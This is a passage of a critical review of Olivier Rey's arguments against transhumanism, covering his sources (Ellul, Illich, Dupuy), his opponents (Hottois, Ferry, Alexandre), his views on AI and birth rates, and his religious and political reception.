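This may explain why people look to technology for a cure, but it explains the wish itself much less well. In *L'avenir du transhumanisme*, a lecture at the Institut Diderot, a Paris think tank, Rey (2019) praises the epic of Gilgamesh as a story that still makes sense to a child. Gilgamesh goes to the end of the world to look for a way not to die, though no machine had diminished him. Rey would reply that the old myths end with someone accepting a limit, while transhumanism rejects every limit. If so, the difference lies in how people respond to the fear of death, and dependence on machines is only one possible reason for that difference.

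### The blade of grass and the selfish gene

The second part of the book rests on the claim, which Barahona Plaza quotes, that transhumanism is the consequence of how human beings treat the nature around them. Rey's main evidence comes from biology. The biologist Jacques Monod admitted that living things carry out a project, although modern science does not allow him to explain anything by its purpose. Richard Dawkins removes purpose from the organism, then brings it back by calling genes selfish. Rey argues that anyone who manages to see a blade of grass or a human being as a mechanism has no reason left not to rebuild it.

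Dawkins can answer that "selfish" is shorthand. Genes don't want anything, but those whose effects help spread copies of themselves become more common. Rey makes a stronger argument when he compares the case for transhumanism with the case for genetically modified crops. Promoters said that the crops would open a new era and end hunger, and also that farmers had been modifying genomes since the Neolithic. The first claim was meant to excite people and the second to reassure them, but a technique that opens a new era needs more scrutiny than the reassurance implies.

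The book's most extreme claim concerns Nazism. Simone Weil, commenting on a passage of *Mein Kampf*, wrote that Hitler had drawn the only reasonable conclusion from modern science's conception of the world. Rey agrees, and writes that today's world, despite its loud anti-Nazism, accepts many of the theses on which Hitler built his doctrine. The best reply is Rey's own point in *Itinéraire de l'égarement* that people cannot learn how to live from a description of objects. A description of struggle in nature therefore gives no one a reason to imitate it, and Hitler's conclusion did not follow from the science. Rey can defend Weil's claim only by assuming that people now accept no source of values besides science.

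### A promise that need not be kept

Rey told the Institut Diderot that large companies' support for transhumanism does not show that its goals are possible, though its defenders use that support as an argument. Investors make mistakes, and a company may back a project because the promise helps its present business, even if nobody ever fulfils it. His example is Google, which had formed alliances with the drug companies Pfizer, Novartis and Sanofi. Its health subsidiary Verily announced in 2017 that it would sequence the genomes of 10,000 people and follow them for at least four years, partly through a watch with sensors, worn all the time. Rey expects some modest benefits from such work, but says that in exchange people become "monitored animals", permanently connected to a system that watches and guides them.

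It is true that funding does not show that a project is feasible, though it does not show that it is impossible either. To explain why business needs the promise, Rey turns to the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, who wrote in 1979 that people no longer believed the stories that had justified science, above all that it would set humanity free, and that efficiency was the only test left. But if innovation is no longer progress, people may wonder why they should exhaust themselves keeping up with it, and such doubts are bad for sales. In *Le serpenteau transhumaniste*, an article based partly on the 2018 book, Rey (2020) concludes that the promises have to grow as confidence in progress shrinks.

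The Verily case only partly supports this. UK Biobank began recruiting in 2006 and enrolled half a million volunteers, who gave blood samples and access to their medical records out of ordinary concern about cancer and heart disease, without any promise of immortality. Rey also objects that constant monitoring contradicts true health, in which people don't think about their health. High blood pressure is a clear counterexample, because it usually has no symptoms until it does serious damage.

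A darker version of Rey's argument appears in the summary of the pocket edition of *Leurre et malheur du transhumanisme* (Rey, 2020): the more the world threatens to collapse, the more someone has to supply the population with exorbitant promises. In the lecture, he supports this with the origin of the word "cyborg", which Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline proposed in 1960 for space travel. They argued that altering the human body for space would be more logical than giving astronauts an earthly environment there. Rey thinks augmentation now has the same purpose on an earth that people are making less habitable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered four futures for humanity. He judged that, over long periods, extinction and a posthuman condition were much more likely than stability or repeated collapse and recovery, an outlook Rey calls survivalism with implants.

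In the debate after the lecture, the historian of science Alexandre Moatti objected that engineers had dreamed of an improved human being in the 1930s, and biologists again in the 1960s. Rey agreed, but said that the dream had then been the next stage of progress and was now a way of escaping threats. His answer fits Bostrom well, but in giving it Rey concedes that the dream can flourish without any fear of collapse, which weakens his general claim. His remark that transhumanists know of the danger "consciously or unconsciously" weakens it further, because no statement of theirs could then count against it.

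To explain why transhumanism's promises work, Rey returns to *Une folle solitude*. Small children depend completely on adults and imagine them to be all-powerful. Rey argues that technology first made individuals more independent, but past a certain threshold they can do nothing without a connection to a vast system, and they console themselves with fantasies of omnipotence. He applies this idea to the serpent's offer in Genesis. Adam and Eve had plenty of other fruit, so the ban on one tree deprived them of nothing and taught them that power includes the ability not to act. The serpent presented the ban as the device of a jealous ruler. They ate to be like gods and became slaves to sin, and Rey says the augmented will likewise become monitored animals.

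He connects these ideas with the Gnostics of the early Christian centuries, who thought of the body as a prison from which knowledge could free the spirit. Their modern successors, in his view, want to subject the material world to the mind. The comparison fits transhumanists who hope to transfer their minds to computers, but it fits poorly those who want to be healthy at 150, since they want to keep their bodies.

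### Objections from Hottois, Ferry and the audience

The Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois gave the most careful defence of enhancement in French. According to Deprez in *Humain, transhumain*, Hottois considered human beings natural cyborgs, for whom even language is a technique. In his view, they may modify themselves because they have no fixed nature, and the line between repairing a body and improving it fades. He argued that people have an ethical duty to fight suffering and death, and that enhancement is a means to do so. He saw no inflated egoism in the wish to avoid death from disease and old age, because every living person wants to go on living. Hottois also wanted philosophers to study transhumanism for itself and not as a symptom of something else, which directly challenges Rey's method.

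Rey did not really meet that challenge. When the physicist Pierre Papon asked in the debate how serious philosophers such as Hottois could accept ideas with no scientific basis, Rey blamed the separation of sciences and humanities in universities, which leaves most philosophers ignorant of natural science. Even if true, this does not address the argument about repair and improvement. A vaccine gives healthy children an immunity they did not have, and few people would refuse it because it improves children instead of repairing them.

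Rey has the stronger argument on competition, however. An athlete who takes drugs may shorten his life, but if winning is his only way out of poverty, the drugs may lengthen it on balance. Employees could face the same choice over implants without anyone forcing them. Credit cards and mobile phones also began as conveniences and soon became hard to live without. Deprez, who admires Hottois's book, makes nearly the same criticism of it. Where people compete for jobs, they may be unable in practice to exercise their right not to enhance themselves.

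Rey's doping example is in some tension with his reply to Luc Perrinot, a physician in the audience. Perrinot said that every attempt to enhance healthy people had failed completely, and Rey replied that this was what he meant by a lure. But doping works well enough to win races, or nobody would have to fear it. Rey can still argue without contradiction that such gains are narrow and carry risks that only a serious illness would justify.

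In *La Révolution transhumaniste* (2016), Luc Ferry, a philosopher and former French education minister, welcomed much of what medicine might do against ageing but opposed merging people with machines. He wanted states to regulate the field instead of banning it or leaving it to the market. In his own book, Rey dismisses such hopes, writing that it is "a sinister joke" to call for unlimited technical development and trust democracy to prevent abuses. The phrase is unfair to Ferry, who does want limits. Some legal limits have also held. France made reproductive cloning a crime in 2004, and no one has shown that a cloned human exists. Rey's argument about competition is a stronger answer, since a country that stops developing a technology may fall under the power of one that continues, as peoples with bows fell to Europeans with gunboats.

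Rey is equally sceptical of Technoprog, a French association that wants augmentation for everyone. He uses a measure of speed that counts the hours a driver works to pay for the car as well as the hours at the wheel. Suppose a car costs €6,000 a year and covers 15,000 kilometres in 400 hours of driving. Someone who earns €12 an hour works 500 hours to pay for it, so their speed by this measure is about 17 kilometres an hour, close to that of a bicycle. Someone who earns €120 an hour works only 50 hours and travels at 33 kilometres an hour, twice as fast in the same car. If the car cost €600 a year, their speeds would be 33 and 37. Spreading a technology therefore leaves a large gap only while it stays expensive, and Rey goes too far when he says that augmentations can only increase inequality.

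Rey told the audience that breaking with technology is extremely dangerous, but so is relying on it too much. He does not propose a ban, but says people should have technology while knowing how to do without it. He illustrated this with a Bangladeshi villager who asked Hillary Clinton whether she had a cow. Clinton did not need one, but she could drink milk only as long as every step in the supply chain between the cow and her refrigerator worked. Rey apologised for such a flat conclusion but said he preferred it to a brilliant one that was false.

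### Chess players and long lives

In the 2014 talk, Rey reassured people who feel inferior to machines by pointing out how narrow the machines are, giving the example that the computer that beats grandmasters can only play chess. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and he expected success within about fifty years. Rey said that nobody boasted any longer of building a computer that could pass. This was already inaccurate, since the inventor Ray Kurzweil had publicly bet that a machine would pass by 2029.

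It has since become out of date. Turing expected questioners to identify the machine at most 70 per cent of the time after five minutes. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute conversations took the language model GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a persona, for the human 73 per cent of the time. In 2026 a single general-purpose model can write software, translate and prove new theorems, including some about partial differential equations, Rey's old field. Machines still have weaknesses, but people can no longer console themselves that each one excels at only one game. If Anders was right about Promethean shame, people should now feel more of it, and Rey would have to answer it on other grounds, for instance that a person's worth does not depend on performance.

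Rey was more cautious in his 2019 lecture. He said that people who predict superintelligence extend curves of technical progress while ignoring financial crises, climate change and shortages, any of which could remove the conditions for that progress. AI capabilities have kept rising through a pandemic and an energy crisis, but seven years is too short to test a warning about the coming decades. Rey made all these remarks before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they are not a judgement on the language models that followed.

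Rey also has doubts about immortality and mind uploading. He argues that engineers first called computers electronic brains, then reversed the metaphor and came to see the brain as a computer that one could upgrade or copy. Thinking also involves the rest of the body, including its hormones. A machine that proves theorems does not refute this, because it need not work like a brain. No one has yet lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in France in 1997 at the age of 122.

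### Fewer births

Rey took up falling birth rates in *Défécondité* (2025). He had discussed the subject briefly in the 2019 debate, when Jean-Pierre Gualezzi, a company director, remarked that people who lived much longer would have fewer children and that society would harden. Rey agreed and quoted Hannah Arendt as saying that birth constantly renews the world. He added that transhumanism, though promoted as radically new, might dry up the main source of novelty. The subject also fits *Une folle solitude*, since people who want to owe nothing to their parents may see little reason to become parents themselves.

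France's fertility rate fell from 2 children per woman in 2014 to 1.56 in 2025, the lowest since the end of the First World War, according to Infuse's *La natalité à l’épreuve de la crise environnementale*. *Les Français·es veulent moins d’enfants* (Bouchet-Valat and Toulemon, 2025) uses national surveys, including one from 2024, and reports that the French also want fewer children. A shortage of housing or childcare could by itself keep people from having the children they want, but a fall in the number they want suggests that their outlook has changed as well. That change could come from new ideas about the roles of women and men or from worry about the climate, and the two demographers examine both.

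The timing makes the self-constructed human less likely to be the main cause. French fertility rose from under 1.7 children per woman in the mid-1990s to about 2 in 2010, as the first children to ride facing forward in pushchairs were having children of their own.

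## Where does Rey stand among French critics of technology?

Rey has won three prizes, according to MDWiki. *Une question de taille* won the Prix Bristol des Lumières for 2014, a prize for essays in the spirit of the Enlightenment. This is an odd honour for a book that blames most present crises on modernity. In 2015 the Fondation Prince Louis de Polignac, which belongs to the Institut de France, gave him its grand prix for his work as a whole. *Leurre et malheur du transhumanisme* won the Prix Jacques Ellul in 2019. This prize fits better because it goes to books that carry on the thought of Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a Bordeaux law professor and Protestant thinker whom French critics of technology still treat as a founder.

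### What he takes from Ellul and Illich

Ellul held that technique develops by its own logic. He used "technique" to mean any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, whether a machine or a filing system. Rey takes from Ellul the view that engineers develop what they can and look for a use afterwards. He quotes Ellul in *Le surhomme, un rêve de l'homme diminué*, the text of a talk Rey gave at the Collège des Bernardins, published in UP' Magazine.

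He also borrows Ellul's account of the sacred, citing the 1954 book *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle*. In this account, modern science stopped people from seeing nature as sacred, and they transferred the feeling to science and technology, which they now both use and surrender to. Yet Rey declines to call transhumanism a religion. He repeats Hannah Arendt's joke that the heel of her shoe did not become a hammer just because she sometimes drove in a nail with it.

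Ellul and Rey disagree about the role of business. Ellul began his 1954 book by saying that attacking capitalism was useless because the machine, not capitalism, had made the modern world. Rey gives companies a much larger role, because he thinks they need extravagant promises to keep people buying. But according to Inf'OGM, he also considers it incoherent to condemn the market without understanding what in people allows and even demands it.

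This makes Rey less of a determinist than Ellul. Rey's explanation assumes that people could refuse technology, since nobody would have to win them over with talk of immortality if technique grew by itself. People sometimes do refuse, as when Germany shut its last three nuclear power stations in April 2023 after decades of protest, although they still worked.

Ellul died four years before Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. Rognon (2017) writes in *Le post-humain* that Ellul hardly knew transhumanism but foresaw it as an extreme form of the technical mentality. Ellul's readers did not all draw the same conclusion from his analysis. Rey points out that Ellul wrote the preface to an early book by Gilbert Hottois, who later defended enhancement. Rey thinks Ellul would have had more trouble with Hottois's later books.

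Rey owes even more to Ivan Illich (1926–2002), a philosopher and dissident Catholic priest. Surprenant describes *Une question de taille* as partly a monograph on Illich, with an appendix on his life and writings. Illich argued that tools and institutions become counterproductive past a certain threshold. Medicine, for example, first cures people, but preventive care on a large enough scale makes them depend on the institutions that look after them. Illich's teacher on this subject was Leopold Kohr, and Rey adds the physics of size to what both men said about societies. Rey also builds on Illich to explain why dependent people dream of augmentation. He thinks earlier critics such as Günther Anders described what modern people had lost but paid too little attention to scale.

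Thresholds are easier to defend in principle than to set. Rey takes up Illich's idea that a car should not go faster than about 25 kilometres an hour, because at higher speeds people lose their relation to the world around them. An ambulance travelling at 25 kilometres an hour needs 48 minutes to cover 20 kilometres, against 15 minutes at 80 kilometres an hour. The right speed therefore depends on the journey. Illich's figure looks far less eccentric in a crowded city, and Paris has limited most of its streets to 30 kilometres an hour since 2021.

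Surprenant doubts that criticism from the 1970s, or from Georg Simmel's early twentieth-century essays on city life, still applies after so much technical change. She has a point about commuting, since an employee who works from home can live far from the office without travelling more each day. The older criticism of dependence on technology still applies better, because the same employee can't work when the network fails.

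Rey is more pessimistic than Illich about what a society can choose. Illich hoped people would agree to limit their tools, but Rey thinks a country that did so could fall under its neighbours' power. He attributes China's enthusiasm for technology to its memory of Western domination between 1850 and 1950. When China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964, Mao said that nobody could laugh at the country any more. Rey calls the resulting dilemma an aporia, a problem with no way out, and seems to regard living with such problems as a normal part of being human.

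### Catastrophe and the social question

Jean-Pierre Dupuy made nearly the same move as Rey, from École polytechnique to philosophy. In *Et l'Ouphipo fut*, Dupuy (2009) credits the change to Illich and to René Girard, the literary critic who argued that people learn what to desire by imitating others. He says he did not become a physicist because his teachers at Polytechnique cared only about skill with equations, not about the paradoxes and quarrels of science. Rey, by contrast, had already done years of research when he changed section. Dupuy also says that France despises people who leave the marked path, a harsher version of Rey's remark about boxes.

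Rey bases his comparison of rich and poor drivers on Dupuy's calculations in the appendix to Illich's *Énergie et équité*.

Dupuy's best-known idea is "enlightened catastrophism", from a 2002 book. He observes that people often know a disaster is coming and still do not believe it, so more information will not make them act. He proposes that they treat the disaster as a fixed part of the future and work back from it to what they must do now. The aim is to make the prediction fail, as when Jonah announces the destruction of Nineveh in the Bible and the city survives because its people repent.

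Rey says that critics have often called him a Cassandra. He replies that if they were better educated, they would know that the disasters she foretold did happen, precisely because nobody would listen to her. This is a good joke but a poor argument, because predictions of disaster can be wrong. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade, and they did not. Rey does add that, unlike Cassandra, he never received the gift of divination from Apollo.

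Dupuy and Rey give different advice, which matches their choice of prophet. Dupuy wants to prevent the catastrophe, while Rey follows Dennis Meadows, who led the 1972 report on the limits to growth. Meadows thought then that the world could still change course, but forty years later he expected violent shocks whatever anyone did and recommended making existing systems more robust instead of more efficient.

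Rey does not want to hasten the shocks. When an audience member at the Institut Diderot asked whether people should, Rey cited the Australian permaculture specialist David Holmgren, who reckons that if a tenth of people in rich countries halved their consumption and moved half their assets into their households and local communities, the banks would fail and bring down the rest of the system. Rey thought this possible, but said that most people depend too directly on the system to want it to fall. Holmgren's proposed cut would reduce total consumption by about 5 per cent. French household consumption fell by more than that in 2020, and the banks survived, although the state spent heavily to support the economy.

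Dupuy and Rey also read visionary talk about technology differently. Dupuy says that people dream science before they do it, and that the prophets of nanotechnology are useful because they reveal the metaphysics that scientists practise without knowing it. One such dream is to replace evolution's tinkering with deliberate design. Rey treats such talk more as advertising. Both can be right, since a company may sell a dream that its engineers sincerely believe in.

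On enhancement, Rey's closest ally is Nicolas Le Dévédec, a sociologist in Montreal. The subtitle of Le Dévédec's 2021 book, which Dupont (2022) discusses in *Nicolas Le Dévédec, Le mythe de l'humain augmenté*, describes it as a political and ecological critique of transhumanism. Rey had already cited two articles that Le Dévédec wrote with colleagues, one on enhancement as a social issue and one on the place of medicines in transhumanist writing, to support his claim that medication is spreading into every part of life.

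The political argument is that enhancement changes individuals and leaves society as it is. Exhausted employees are less likely to demand shorter hours if they can take a stimulant that works. Rey says that for transhumanists "the social question does not exist". They address each person separately and do not ask what a society of augmented people would be like. He found something obscene in promises to push back death while life expectancy in the United States was falling. Much of that fall came from drug overdoses and suicides, which a treatment for ageing would not have prevented.

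In his article on Genesis, Rey adds a threat that Le Dévédec's readers would recognise. Households already struggle with unavoidable bills, and implants would bring more for maintenance and updates. People could not rebel like the Gilets jaunes, the French protesters who began blocking roundabouts in 2018, because those in charge could switch off the implants remotely. No government has done this. In a milder, accidental case, the American company Second Sight stopped making its retinal implants in 2019 and, as its money ran out, left several hundred blind people with devices that nobody would repair.

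Rey and Le Dévédec propose different remedies. In an earlier book, Le Dévédec contrasted transhumanism with the Enlightenment hope of improving human life through politics, a hope he wants to recover. Rey traces transhumanism to modern thinking itself and looks for help in the old myths. A reader can therefore accept what Rey says about employers and drug companies without accepting his history of modernity.

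### Catholic hosts and other readers

Many of Rey's hosts and readers are Catholic. He has spoken at the Collège des Bernardins, which the diocese of Paris runs, and at the Rimini Meeting, the summer festival of the Italian Catholic movement Communion and Liberation. At Rimini he presented *Itinerari dello smarrimento*, the Italian translation of his first essay, which Ares published in 2013. Fighera, writing in an Italian Catholic daily, welcomed the book as a return to wonder and to the search for truth. He also picked out a passage in which Rey complains that philosophers now live exactly like everyone else, whereas ancient philosophers gave their philosophy weight by living it.

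The Madrid publisher Homo Legens published a Spanish translation of the book on transhumanism in 2019, and Barahona Plaza reviewed it warmly for a journal of the Universidad Francisco de Vitoria, a Catholic university. He defends the Bible against the charge that it taught people to exploit nature, noting that Genesis tells them to tend the earth as well as subdue it. None of Rey's books seems to have appeared in English.

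Rey's audience extends beyond Catholics. He wrote the article on Genesis for a study day of the Université populaire du judaïsme in Paris in May 2019, where he admitted that he knew no Hebrew and would follow Greek and Latin interpretations. He has written for *Relations*, a left-leaning review that Jesuits founded in Montreal. Inf'OGM, which has no religious purpose, praised him as a scientist who does not worship science, and also recommended *Une question de taille*. Seuil, Gallimard and Stock, all general publishers, published most of his essays. When Rey revised *Une question de taille* in 2022, he moved it from Stock to the paperback series of Desclée de Brouwer, a house with Catholic roots.

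Rey's connection to religion gives opponents an easy way to describe him. In December 2017 he debated Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon and entrepreneur, on Alain Finkielkraut's radio programme *Répliques*. *L'homme du futur* (de Lorgeril, 2020) reports that Alexandre asked for a middle way between the megalomania of the technology giants and religions that teach people to accept death. Alexandre expected the main debate of the future to be between "bioconservatives" and transhumanists. This division fits Rey's reading of the forbidden fruit much better than it fits his arguments about cost, competition and surveillance, which an atheist can accept.

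The ecological review *Limite*, which publicised a day of discussion about Rey's work, shows how hard it is to place such ideas politically. Flipo (2019), in an article also titled *Limite*, calls the review conservative but not far-right. It grew partly out of the 2013 protests against same-sex marriage, and its contributors included socialists as well as admirers of Viktor Orbán's policies. Flipo also examines the 2014 manifesto behind the review, *Nos Limites*, which argues that any attempt by human beings to construct themselves ends in totalitarianism. Rey makes a similar criticism of the self-constructed human, although he treats it as a fantasy more than as a road to dictatorship.

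The review printed about 3,000 copies an issue. Lesch writes in *Französische Kontroversen zur Programmatik einer ganzheitlichen Ökologie* that the review's editor, Paul Piccarreta, closed it in 2022 after 27 issues because he did not want readers to class its criticism of capitalism with reactionary attacks on modernity.

### Nostalgia and conservative politics

Luc Ferry made the most severe version of the political charge. Lesch recalls that in 1992 Ferry linked ecological thought with the ideas of nature found in Romanticism and National Socialism. The link does not refute anything. The Nazi government passed a law protecting animals in 1933, but that does not bring people who oppose cruelty to animals any closer to Nazism. Rey cannot easily give this answer, though, since he used the same kind of argument when he linked the modern scientific outlook with Hitler's doctrine.

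A milder charge is that criticism of technology helps the far right whatever the critics intend. François (2022), in *En vert et contre tous*, shows that the radical right uses shared themes, such as the rejection of modernity and of consumer society, to approach movements that are otherwise far from it. This is a reason for critics to choose their company carefully, but it does not make the themes right-wing. The history is mixed too. According to a review in La Vie des idées (2016) of a history of French opposition to machines, reactionaries and traditionalists were the exception to an almost religious faith in progress from the mid-nineteenth century. Workers had also rejected machines that destroyed their jobs, until the unions turned to bargaining over wages and conditions. Ellul does not fit the conservative picture either. Flipo notes that he defended a medical centre that allowed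 abortions, despite his religious views.

The quarrel continues among activists. In Ricochets' *Qui a peur de la critique anti-industrielle ?*, an anti-industrial collective lists the accusations made against its own side, including "proto-fascist". In December 2025 several groups in Lille warned of a repressed fascism in ecology and named two anti-technology groups. Friends of one of the two, Pièces et main d'œuvre, replied in equally violent terms on its website with *Lille et les techies néo-bolcheviques*, whose title calls the accusers neo-Bolshevik techies.

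Surprenant's objection is aimed at Rey in particular and is harder to dismiss. Kohr believed that numbers alone lower people's morality and that crime grows with the size of a society. This reminds her of late nineteenth-century crowd psychologists such as Gustave Le Bon, whose fear of the masses returns with every panic about population or migration. Kohr's claim about crime is wrong as a general rule. Jamaica, with fewer than three million people, has long had one of the highest murder rates in the world, while Japan, with more than 120 million, has one of the lowest. But Rey's more limited argument, that one person cannot help an unlimited number of others, does not depend on the belief that crowds are wicked.

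Rey's political statements do not place him clearly on the left or the right. He calls transhumanism "an ideology of the rich" and says that anyone who denies it would increase inequality is dishonest or blind, a position the left could adopt. He also says that maturity means living within limits and that people today no longer measure up to the old myths, views that conservatives could adopt.

An older and simpler charge against critics of technology is nostalgia. In *C'était mieux avant !* (2017), the philosopher Michel Serres made fun of grumpy grandfathers who think everything was better in the past. Alexandre spoke more crudely of impotent old men. Serres had strong facts to support him. About 50 of every 1,000 babies born in France in 1950 died before their first birthday, compared with about 4 today. Rey replied that many video games are set in a twilight world, although neither their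 designers nor their players are old. His example shows that gloom isn't limited to the old, but it doesn't show that the gloom is justified.

Rey has a better reply to optimists such as Johan Norberg and Steven Pinker. He accuses them of choosing statistics that suit them and leaving out the waste of resources and destruction of nature that accompany present prosperity. That prosperity may be like spending an inheritance, which can let someone live better every year until it runs out. This argument is a forecast and does not require believing that people used to be happier. It may be wrong, since people also find substitutes for what they use up, but figures on infant mortality cannot show whether prosperity will last.

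The charge does hold against one claim Rey made to the Institut Diderot, that modern people are more helpless before death than all their predecessors. His evidence was Tolstoy's *The Death of Ivan Ilyich*, in which a judge dies in terror among relatives who pretend that he will recover, and only Gerasim, a young peasant servant, comforts him. But the story describes one frightened man and makes no comparison with earlier centuries. Cicely Saunders, who opened St Christopher's Hospice in London in 1967, gave dying patients honest company like Gerasim's, along with pain relief that no peasant in Tolstoy's Russia could have had.
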